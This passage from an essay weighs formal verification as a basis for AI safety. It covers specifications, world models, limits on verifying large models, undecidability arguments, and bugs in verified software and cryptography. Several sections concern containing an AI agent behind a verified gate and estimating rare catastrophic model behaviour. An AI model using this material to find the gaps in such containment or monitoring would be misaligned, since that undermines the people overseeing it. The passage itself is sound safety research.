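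The rule does not require the car to brake when the reference network *g* misses a pedestrian. If *g* and the car's own perception network learned from similar pictures, they may well miss the same people, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The rule also isn't compact, because nobody can read *g* and judge whether it is right. The paper suggests that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks. A certificate would then mean that a car agrees with the regulator's network. That would have some value, but the regulator would have to establish by testing that its own network recognises pedestrians.

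Dalrymple and colleagues are more favourable to this approach. They rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would give if it worked, and they place logic with neural components for hard concepts above hand-written rules for limited properties. A rule that mentions pedestrians covers more of what people care about than one that mentions pixels, but an inspector has far fewer ways to check that the neural version works.

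Researchers also generate specifications from data. *AutoSpec* (2024) does this because human-written specifications are scarce, and reports better results than expert-written ones across four domains. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) generated thirty specifications for networks that choose video quality and one for a network that manages internet congestion, then ran a verifier on trained networks and found violations of some of the specifications. A violation of a hand-written specification means that the network is wrong, but when the specification is inferred from data, either could be wrong, and someone has to check which. Data also provide the least information about rare events, which were the main reason for wanting a proof.

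### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues think much of this effort is misplaced. They agree that specifying a learned component may be impossible if its task amounts to a version of the Turing test, but argue that it may also be unnecessary, and that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. For a self-driving car, the property is that whenever the car is moving, it stays at least a minimum distance from every object. This property doesn't involve any learned component, and it doesn't need the word "pedestrian" because it applies to all objects, including mannequins.

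I think this is the best of the substitutes, since it specifies what people actually want from the car.

A proof that a car never hits a stationary object still depends on perception. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop, so the proof has to assume that the car's sensors report every object in its path from at least that far away. This is weaker than assuming that the sensors can recognise pedestrians, because they need only detect that something is there, but somebody still has to justify it, probably by testing.

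The rule also needs exceptions. If someone steps off the kerb five metres ahead, no controller can keep the required distance, so the designers have to exclude people who enter the road too late for the car to stop.

Seshia and colleagues propose finding assumptions about the surroundings that are enough to guarantee the property and that the car can monitor as it drives. A car can check that its camera works and that the road is dry. Checking for objects it failed to see is harder, although a second kind of sensor helps.

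The approach suits cars because instruments can measure distance, but a chatbot's advice has no comparable quantity to measure. For a chatbot, the whole system includes the person who takes the advice, and specifying that system's behaviour again requires defining harm.

### How a world model limits a proof

Engineers have long included a model of a system's environment in their proofs. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) gives the example of verifying a device driver against a model of the operating system. An operating system is easier to model than a physical environment such as a street, because it is code with a definite interface.

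A model can account for an unpredictable world by including everything that might happen. Suppose another aircraft is flying at the same altitude at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute, and the model makes no assumption about where its pilot will turn. After *τ* minutes, the aircraft could be anywhere within 8*τ* miles of its present position. To guarantee five miles of separation, a planned route must by then be at least 5 + 8*τ* miles from that position. That distance is 13 miles after one minute and 85 after ten, when the route must be outside a circle 170 miles across.

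A model that allows the other pilot any behaviour is sound, but it raises too many false alarms to be useful in busy airspace. Seshia and colleagues expect the same problem in city traffic. Designers can instead assume that the other pilot follows the flight plan, which makes the proof useful, but the model is then wrong if the pilot deviates from the plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − *ε*)^*n* on the probability that the model stays right for *n* steps, where *ε* limits the chance of an error at the next step if the model has been right so far. At *ε* = 0.001, the bound is about 99% after ten steps and 37% after a thousand. Keeping it at 99% over a thousand steps requires an *ε* of about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that *ε* is this low takes roughly 300,000 independent steps without a model error, so the proof still has the sampling problem it was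 supposed to solve.

The 37% is a lower bound, and the true figure may be much higher, because an error in the model need not cause harm and errors may cluster. For example, if the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong from the start and is otherwise right for the whole run, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence however long the run is.

The bound can also be worse if *ε* limits only the chance of error at each step taken on its own. If that chance is at most 0.1%, errors could still be spread so that exactly one occurs in every run of a thousand steps. The only safe bound is then 1 − *nε*, which is zero. This matters in practice with a capable planner, because it searches for actions that look good according to the model, and some of those look good only because the model is wrong. An *ε* measured on ordinary behaviour may be far too low for such a planner.

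### The dispute over DNA machines

The sharpest disagreement about premise 2 concerns machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to prove that what they make is safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that scientists don't yet understand everything in human DNA, let alone what an arbitrary new sequence would do to a person.

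He wants formal verification as part of a portfolio. He objects that world models move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to be convinced that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Other critics object more generally that a proof is about symbols, and biology has no complete set of rules to turn into symbols. They also argue that the most serious threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are the hardest things to model. Even a perfect model would need data about its starting state that nobody can collect, such as the condition of every cell in a patient.

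Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a proof doesn't need that much detail. For example, the energy of a weight on a frictionless spring, ½*mv*² + ½*kx*², never changes, where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the rest position. If the energy is at most *E*, the weight can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its rest position. Proving this doesn't require simulating the motion or knowing exactly where the weight started.

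This counters the claim that safety proofs require full simulations and exact starting data. But it works because physicists know a quantity that the spring conserves, and biologists have nothing comparable for the effect of a virus on a body.

The other main reply is to ask a narrower question. Dalrymple and colleagues list, among tasks that don't require complex specifications, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Let *D* be a list of forbidden sequences. The specification is that no sequence the machine makes contains any sequence in *D*. This is compact, and ordinary programming can meet it. But it doesn't protect against a pathogen that isn't on the list, or against a buyer who orders a listed one in pieces.

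Critics and defenders are partly arguing about different versions of the machine. The same paper also describes one that rejects any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or toxin, and the objections about microbiology apply fully to that version. Some defenders suggest a compromise in which the machine refuses any sequence coding for a protein that might let a virus enter a human cell. This would block some useful gene therapies and still need a trustworthy model of how proteins interact, but it would require far less biology than predicting the course of a disease.

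Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. This is true, and a fair answer to anyone who rejects proof for making assumptions at all. It is less effective against Hatfield-Dodds, since a written list of threats also makes assumptions explicit. A mathematical model does more than such a list because it lets people derive consequences they couldn't trace by hand. This is valuable for aircraft, where the equations are good, but worth little where the equations are guesses.

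They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only one route to disaster, while a safety proof has to cover them all. The AI's own world model may also be as unreadable as the rest of the network.

For DNA machines, the narrow specification has a practical advantage over the broad one because an engineer can prove the screening program correct for *every* possible list *D*. Biologists can then add a newly discovered pathogen without anyone repeating the proof. The theorem covers only the matching, so the people who maintain the list must still judge what is dangerous.

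## Why large models are hard to verify

Premise 3 is that someone can prove that a useful mechanism meets its specification. The proof for the email gate took a few lines. A rule for a large language model, such as "never output this password", is just as easy to specify, but nobody has a practical way to prove that the model obeys it on its own.

People give three explanations for why large models are hard to verify, and often fail to distinguish them: checking every case takes too much computation, trained networks lack the structure that would allow a shorter proof, and theorems of logic make verification impossible. The theorems matter least for a standard, although they seem the most conclusive.

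### The cost of checking every case

Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For a fixed on-off pattern, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check a linear requirement on it. But there can be too many patterns to check one by one. A network with 300 units can have up to 2^300, or about 10^90.

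Good verifiers skip most of the patterns, but no known algorithm avoids this growth for every network. Deciding whether any input breaks a linear requirement on a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of those problems asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". A small network can encode it. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let its output be the sum of these terms:

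- For each clause, a term such as max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)). This is zero when the clause is true and positive when all three of its parts are false.
- For each variable, the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*, which equals *a* − max(0, 2*a* − 1). This is zero only when *a* is exactly 0 or 1.

The output can reach zero only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause, so proving that the output is always above zero means proving that no such assignment exists. The network needs only one hidden layer for this.

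Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. If so, every verifier will be slow on some networks, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. For example, if all the weights in a ReLU network are positive, raising an input never lowers the output. The largest output over a range of inputs then occurs when every input is at its maximum, and a verifier can find it by running the network once. A certification body has to verify the networks companies submit, which aren't constructed to encode logic problems.

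Language models are transformers, which take a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) as input. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many inputs, so checking them all is possible in principle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of twenty tokens, and doubling the prompt length squares that number.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

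Checking every input treats the network as a black box. The example with positive weights shows that a proof can be much shorter when someone knows how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers small enough to check on every input. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences is 99.92%.

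Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on this accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights, a mathematical argument that this number cannot exceed the model's true accuracy for any weights, and a record of running the program on a particular model. They measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

To find shorter proofs, they first worked out how the models solve the task. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each token influences the output. In these models, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention and the model copies it.

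| Method of proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with a correction for shared inputs | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, without the correction | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second method relies on a theorem that if this kind of transformer is right on certain simple sequences, it is also right on more complicated ones made from the same numbers. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

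The shorter proofs save another factor of sixteen by bounding parts of the model separately, which loses information about how they interact. Suppose one part can push the answer five units in the wrong direction and another can push it four, but never both on the same input. A proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for an error of nine units. The correction in the third row rules out some of these impossible combinations and doubles the accuracy the proof can guarantee.

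Even the 95.3% bound is a weak safety guarantee. It allows about 790,000 wrong answers, while a typical model gives about 13,000. A few thousand random tests would estimate the accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, though with statistical confidence rather than proof. A bound on average accuracy also doesn't show which inputs fail, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

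### Why noise makes proofs fail

In these models, the table that sets attention for each pair of numbers consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. The rest of the table looks like noise and has little effect on the models' answers.

The table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes many operations. To reduce this work, Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix by its main pattern and bounding the remainder. They didn't know how the remainders combined, so they had to assume the worst case, in which the remainders reinforced each other as much as possible. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing about accuracy.

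Depth makes this worse. Suppose each layer of a network can at most double any error it receives, and approximating the layer adds a new error of up to 0.01. After *L* layers, the bound on the total error is 0.01 × (2^*L* − 1), which is about 10 after ten layers and 10,000 after twenty. In the real network, the errors may mostly cancel, but we can't use this in a proof without showing why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. If they are right, faster computers will help with checking cases but much less with noise.

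Understanding a network better helps with verifying it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies small networks that learn operations similar to adding hours on a clock. It reports that a better explanation of how these networks work led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds.

These proofs still required people to work out a new argument for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of "features". The proof handles the features one at a time, so it accumulates errors wherever several features affect the same unit.

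In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the feature activity at an average unit. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the model almost as well. But on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gives meaningful bounds only for certain individual layers, not for the whole model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 5,000 times as many.

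### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might get around the noise by settling for estimates that are right in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a research programme of this kind. The Center, a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to estimate, without waiting for examples, how often a model will behave catastrophically.

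Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which occurs once in a million inputs. If they are independent, all three occur together once in 10^18 inputs. Finding such an input by random sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

A proof could multiply the probabilities only after showing that the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product. The Center's estimators instead assume that things are unrelated unless the network's structure suggests otherwise. This lets them treat unexplained errors as likely to cancel, which avoids the problem with noise.

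Each estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of the network's structure in a formal language. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is always an explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time.

The estimator isn't allowed to assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 for each of 2^*n* possible inputs, and the explanation gives no reason to expect any 1s. If the estimator then checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, its estimate of the average output is only 100/2^*n*, whereas a method based on sampling would give an estimate of 1.

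*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can work for simple networks with random weights. The method calculates the average activity in each layer, how pairs of units vary together, and more complicated statistics of this kind, then uses them to calculate the same statistics for the next layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, for which testing works least well.

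These networks were untrained, however, so they lacked the structure that training creates. Wu and colleagues' theorems also bound only the average error over random choices of weights, so the estimate for any one network could be far off.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Alignment Research Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure it wants to explain, and that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Another worry is that scrambled weights could defeat any analysis of a finished network, since most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its output for each input. The Center therefore plans to follow the network's structure as it forms during training.

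A certification body can check a proof without trusting the company that supplied it. But it would have no routine way to notice if a company left a correlation out of its explanation, an omission that could lower the estimate from one in a million to one in 10^18. To build its own explanation, the certification body might need access to the whole training run.

### What the undecidability theorems say

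Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. A perfect verifier for the three-email limit would make such an algorithm possible. Given any program *M*, someone could write a new program that simulates *M* without sending anything and then, if *M* halts, sends four unapproved emails at once. The new program breaks the limit exactly when *M* halts, so checking it with the verifier would also decide whether *M* halts, and therefore no such verifier can exist.

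Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving a property of a particular program. The email gate, for example, has such a proof.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

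In the simplest version of the proof, a program *G* queries the AI about whether *G* always halts. If the AI answers yes, *G* loops forever. Otherwise *G* stops. A safe AI can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. So *G* stops, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove this in a few lines. The AI can't itself answer that *G* halts, so it is not an AGI.

The argument is valid, but "safe" here means truthful. An AI that gives accurate instructions for making nerve gas is safe by this definition, as is one that answers "don't know" to everything. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) uses the clearer terms "accurate" and "human-level reasoning". It also extends the result to other properties, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. A version with a time limit still holds. For any limit *T*, there is a program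 that people can quickly prove will not halt within *T* steps, although the AI needs nearly *T* steps to find this out.

This is a weaker limit on AI than it sounds, because the same argument applies to people. If a program asks Alice whether it will halt and runs forever if she says yes, Alice can't correctly say yes, but her colleague can. A second AI could likewise answer the question about the first, though Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the second would then have a question of its own that it couldn't answer. A certification body doesn't need the AI to answer every question about itself, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

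### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broader claim that verifiably safe AGI is impossible. He defines a safety property as a set of functions that a program might compute, and an AGI as a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction.

For an AGI that isn't changing, he relies mainly on Rice's theorem. One objection is that real computers are finite. He answers with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds on every possible finite machine. But certification bodies deal with specific machines, and he grants that an algorithm can settle the question for any one finite machine, although this may take impractically long.

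He then considers a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule will change its safety status, provided that certain conditions hold, including that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. He concludes that even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. On this view, a certificate can last only if the system's behavior has stopped changing.

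This conclusion does not follow from the theorem, as Gumbau Mezquita's own example shows. There, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes every answer except possibly the one for input 0. No modified program is safe, so anyone who knows the current version is safe can correctly predict that the next one won't be. Only the current version's safety is undecidable, again by Rice's theorem. The conclusion is true for some other modification rules, but not for all that meet the theorem's conditions.

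A company can also choose a rule that lets an agent install a new version of itself only with a machine-checked proof that the new version obeys the email limit and keeps this same requirement for future versions. Under this rule, if the first version obeys the limit and the checker is sound, every later version also obeys it by induction.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting how a system can modify itself may avoid his theorem, but he counts this as a loss of generality. By his definition, an agent that can't make unproved changes isn't an AGI, so his impossibility result depends partly on how he defines AGI.

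### What a standard gives up by requiring proof

A standard can require proof without a method that works for every program, because the company can choose a design that is easy to verify. The company can find the proof however it likes, and the certification body only has to check it. Some programming languages already work this way. If a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program written in it halts, even though no algorithm can decide halting for programs in general. The restriction also excludes some harmless programs.

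Rice's theorem implies that such a standard will always exclude some safe designs. Suppose every program that obeyed the email limit had a proof of this in some fixed, sound proof system. One could then search through all possible proofs for a given program while running it on more and more inputs, looking for a violation. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, so this procedure would decide whether any program obeys the limit, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

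But these arguments don't show that the standard would exclude anything people want to build. Their unprovable programs contain halting puzzles, and no company has a reason to submit such a program for approval. Gumbau Mezquita describes a more practical problem, that an AI that must prove each action safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This problem can be minor for simple mechanisms. For example, the monitor that Sistla and colleagues built blocked few harmless runs.

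The drawback would be much greater if a standard required a proof that a large language model itself never does something harmful. With current methods, this would exclude every frontier model, including any that are safe. Checking cases takes too much computation, and the models lack structure that a proof could use, though better methods or different designs might overcome these problems. A standard could avoid most of this drawback by requiring a proof about the gate instead, because the proof of the email limit holds for any model behind the gate.

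## What a proof leaves uncovered in a deployed system

Premise 4 is that the proof carries over to the deployed system. The induction for the email gate was about a list of times and four kinds of step, but the company deploys a program. A compiler turns that program into machine code, which sends mail through an operating system and a library that other people wrote. Any of these can break the three-email limit even though the theorem is true.

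In the verified software that engineers have used so far, the verified parts have a very good record, much better than that of the code around them.

### Verified systems that held up

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs out of each other's memory. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its C code correct, meaning that the code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, note that this rules out whole families of bugs that attackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and that the kernel also guarantees integrity and confidentiality.

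The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof had about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, although roughly half of that went into reusable tools and methods. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly language were correct.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 against attack in its HACMS programme, which rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and later of Boeing's unmanned helicopter, Little Bird. The programme's red team of professional attackers had six weeks with the quadcopter and its source code and failed to take it over. On the helicopter, the red team started with full control of the section of the computer that ran the camera. They could crash the camera software, but they couldn't get out of that section or disturb the flight.

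An AI agent behind a gate is in much the same position as those attackers, because it already controls one component and the gate has to contain it. Six weeks without a break-in is only a test result, though the attackers were at least searching for flaws.

Fisher and colleagues list several reasons why projects like this became possible, including faster computers, more automation, and teams developing the code and proofs together instead of trying to verify finished programs.

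Compilers allow a more direct comparison. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces is equivalent to the source program. In a 2011 study, Yang, Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If two compiled versions of a valid program print different answers, at least one compiler is wrong.

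Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers over three years. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point. CompCert's errors came from its unverified front end and from a gap in its description of the PowerPC processor, which put no limit on the size of a number that has to fit in 16 bits. The other compilers also had many bugs in their optimising stages. CompCert's optimising stages had been proved correct, and about six years of processor time spent testing them found no wrong code.

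### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it even when machines crash and messages go missing. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right.

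They found sixteen bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool report an incorrect program as verified. The other two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for example, doesn't guarantee that a client's request takes effect exactly once.

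Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's shim treated the result of a single operating system call as a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only half of the request had arrived. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, although the algorithm had been verified only for a reliable network. If the network duplicated a message, a server could apply an old update a second time and overwrite a newer one.

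The email gate could fail in the same way. If the connection to the mail server sometimes delivers a release twice, people can receive six emails when the log has only three entries, even though every line of the induction is correct.

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and didn't look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware. Their result is still encouraging for proof, since they found that even mature unverified systems have many bugs in their protocols. It also suggests testing the components that contained the bugs, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code. A toolkit that tests just those components detects thirteen of the sixteen bugs they found.

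Firefox and Linux use HACL\*, a library of verified cryptography. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, says that it consists of 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, which makes up about 1% of the code. Bhargavan helped write HACL\*, so he isn't neutral, but his account fits what Fonseca and colleagues found in other people's systems.

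### Thirteen bugs in verified cryptography

Bhargavan was writing during a dispute about libcrux, a newer, partly verified cryptographic library written in the programming language Rust. He is chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops it. Libcrux includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method for signing messages. Both are US standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to Cryspen's slides for the OpenSSL Conference, Firefox, OpenSSH and the messaging app Signal use its ML-KEM code.

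*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, a cryptographic audit firm, and his quarrel with Cryspen became bitter, so his tone needs some discounting. But anyone can check the bugs he reports against the public code.

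One of the nine concerns the counter that hpke-rs uses to number the messages in a session. The library must never use the same number twice with the same key. If it does, an attacker who sees both encrypted messages can combine them to learn about their contents and, with some ciphers, can also forge new messages. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains that the library kept the count in 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion messages. The code checked for overflow, but it compared the count with a limit far larger than any 32-bit number, so the check could never detect an overflow.

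Rust stops the program when such a counter overflows in a debugging build, but in the builds that customers run, the counter silently went back to zero and the numbers began to repeat. A session sending 100,000 messages a second would reach that point in about twelve hours. Few sessions come near this, but "no number repeats" is a short specification, and trying to prove it would probably have exposed the mistake.

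Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* describes. The Cryspen libraries offer an example of each:

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific instructions don't behave as the model assumes | The substitute for an instruction that some ARM chips lack used the wrong arguments, so the same seed produced different keys on different machines |
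| Code that calls a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error | A verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the unverified code around it crashed the program |
| The specification leaves out a rule that real uses need | Anyone could turn a valid signature into a second valid signature, which matters for systems such as Bitcoin |
| Code that joins verified parts contains a slip | A loop that should have checked the current row's count checked the previous row's |
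| The specification or the proof is wrong | A formula in the ML-KEM specification contained the wrong constant |

Bhargavan says that he introduced the ARM bug himself, in code that never ran on the machines he used for testing.

### A specification with the wrong constant

ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and compresses them to *d* bits to save space. To decompress a value *y*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329/2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually do this kind of rounding by adding half the divisor before dividing, then discarding the remainder. The divisor here is 2^*d*, so the right formula is (3,329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down.

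Cryspen's formal specification added 1,664 instead, which is half of 3,329, rounded down. That constant is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and the specification's author had apparently reused it. With *d* = 4, the specification gives 312 for *y* = 1, where the correct answer is 208, and 104 for *y* = 0, where the correct answer is 0.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes this bug and claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for the five values of *d* it lists. This is true for *d* = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but not for *d* = 11. There, the two constants are 1,664 and 1,024, and after rounding down they give the same answer for 0 and for about two thirds of the other inputs.

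The first version of the specification file, from August 2024, contained the wrong constant, but the Rust code that people run used the right one. The code therefore did not meet the specification. A sound verifier would have rejected any proof that it did, and somebody would have noticed the error. But the build accepted the relevant module without checking its proof. Symbolic Software publicly reported the error in February 2026.

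Another of the four was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit values, which run from 0 to 4,095, always fit in one bit. The build skipped that proof as well, because by default it accepted any module listed as slow without checking its proofs. Cryspen's status page marked the module as verified for correctness.

Running all the proofs would not have caught every error. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes a specification of multiplication that takes two numbers, ignores the second and squares the first. Cryspen had hidden this definition from the solver and supplied axioms describing how multiplication should behave. The solver accepts axioms without proof, so it could not detect that the definition contradicted them.

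None of the four errors changed what the deployed library computes. Bhargavan's statement that nobody had found a bug in the verified code is therefore defensible if "verified code" means the Rust code that runs. It is much harder to defend if the term includes the specifications and proofs, which a certifier relies on.

### What Cryspen claimed and what it checked

Bhargavan acknowledges that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux is a pre-release library with both verified and unverified code, and that users have to trust the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. A compiler can also undo precautions against timing attacks, in which someone learns a secret by measuring how long a program takes to run. Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program resists these attacks.

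The tools he asks users to trust include hax, which translates Rust into F\*, the language in which Cryspen writes its proofs. Cryspen's *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* says that hax turns each Rust function into an equivalent one in F\*. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examines the 35 phases of this translation and argues that some can distort properties that matter for security. If so, a property proved for the F\* translation may not hold for the original Rust program.

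Bhargavan also says that nobody can merge a change until the build has verified all the code again. Symbolic Software searched the whole repository and found no script or automatic check that ever turned on the slow proofs. Both can be true in a sense, because a build can run after every change and still accept the slow modules unchecked. But a customer who read Bhargavan's description would have expected the build to check those modules too.

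The circulating figure of 58.4% for the share of deployed ML-KEM code with checked proofs comes from flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post strongly on Kobeissi's side. The post also says that the version for ARM chips, which most phones use, had no checked proofs. For ML-DSA, Symbolic Software lists 27 modules that Cryspen meant to verify in full, mostly arithmetic and encoding. The build accepted some modules without proof, including the top-level code for signing, checking signatures and generating keys.

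A percentage like this is a poor guide to risk. Arithmetic is prone to subtle errors, so proving it correct is very valuable even if half of the library remains unproved. According to Cryspen's slides, the company was verifying its own code when it discovered KyberSlash, a timing flaw also present in widely used unverified implementations. But a signature checker that accepts invalid signatures is broken even if its arithmetic is correct.

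Kobeissi compares Cryspen with Amazon, which also maintains partly verified cryptography, and finds the same five types of failure in both, but the companies manage them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, Amazon says openly that its proofs cover only parts of its libraries, checks the proofs automatically after every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platform.

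mlkem-native, the ML-KEM code in Amazon's library, has a document devoted to the scope, assumptions and risks of its formal verification proofs. It includes an invitation for readers to suggest risks it omits.

Amazon's work also shows why a certifier has to ask which property each proof covers. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) list 191 proofs of memory safety and type safety for the ML-KEM code in C. These proofs show that the code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, but not that it computes ML-KEM correctly. Another 36 proofs cover the assembly code, including its functional correctness and a guarantee that its running time doesn't depend on secrets. Even so, *Understanding Formal Verification*, a 2026 talk at the ICMC conference on cryptographic modules, used the same code as a case study of what a chosen verification method can miss.

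Companies can reduce what a proof leaves uncovered. In *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications*, Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues (2025) verified key components of Sandwich, a layer of code through which developers call other cryptographic libraries. Several of Cryspen's bugs were in this kind of code. Apple has published its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code with proofs that it follows the two standards, so outsiders can examine the specification as well as the program.

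### Rounding errors in verified networks

Proofs about neural networks have another weak point, because many verifiers model the network as doing exact arithmetic on real numbers, which computers don't do. A computer typically stores each number in a network to a limited precision, often about seven significant digits, and rounds after every operation, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 can give 100,000,000.

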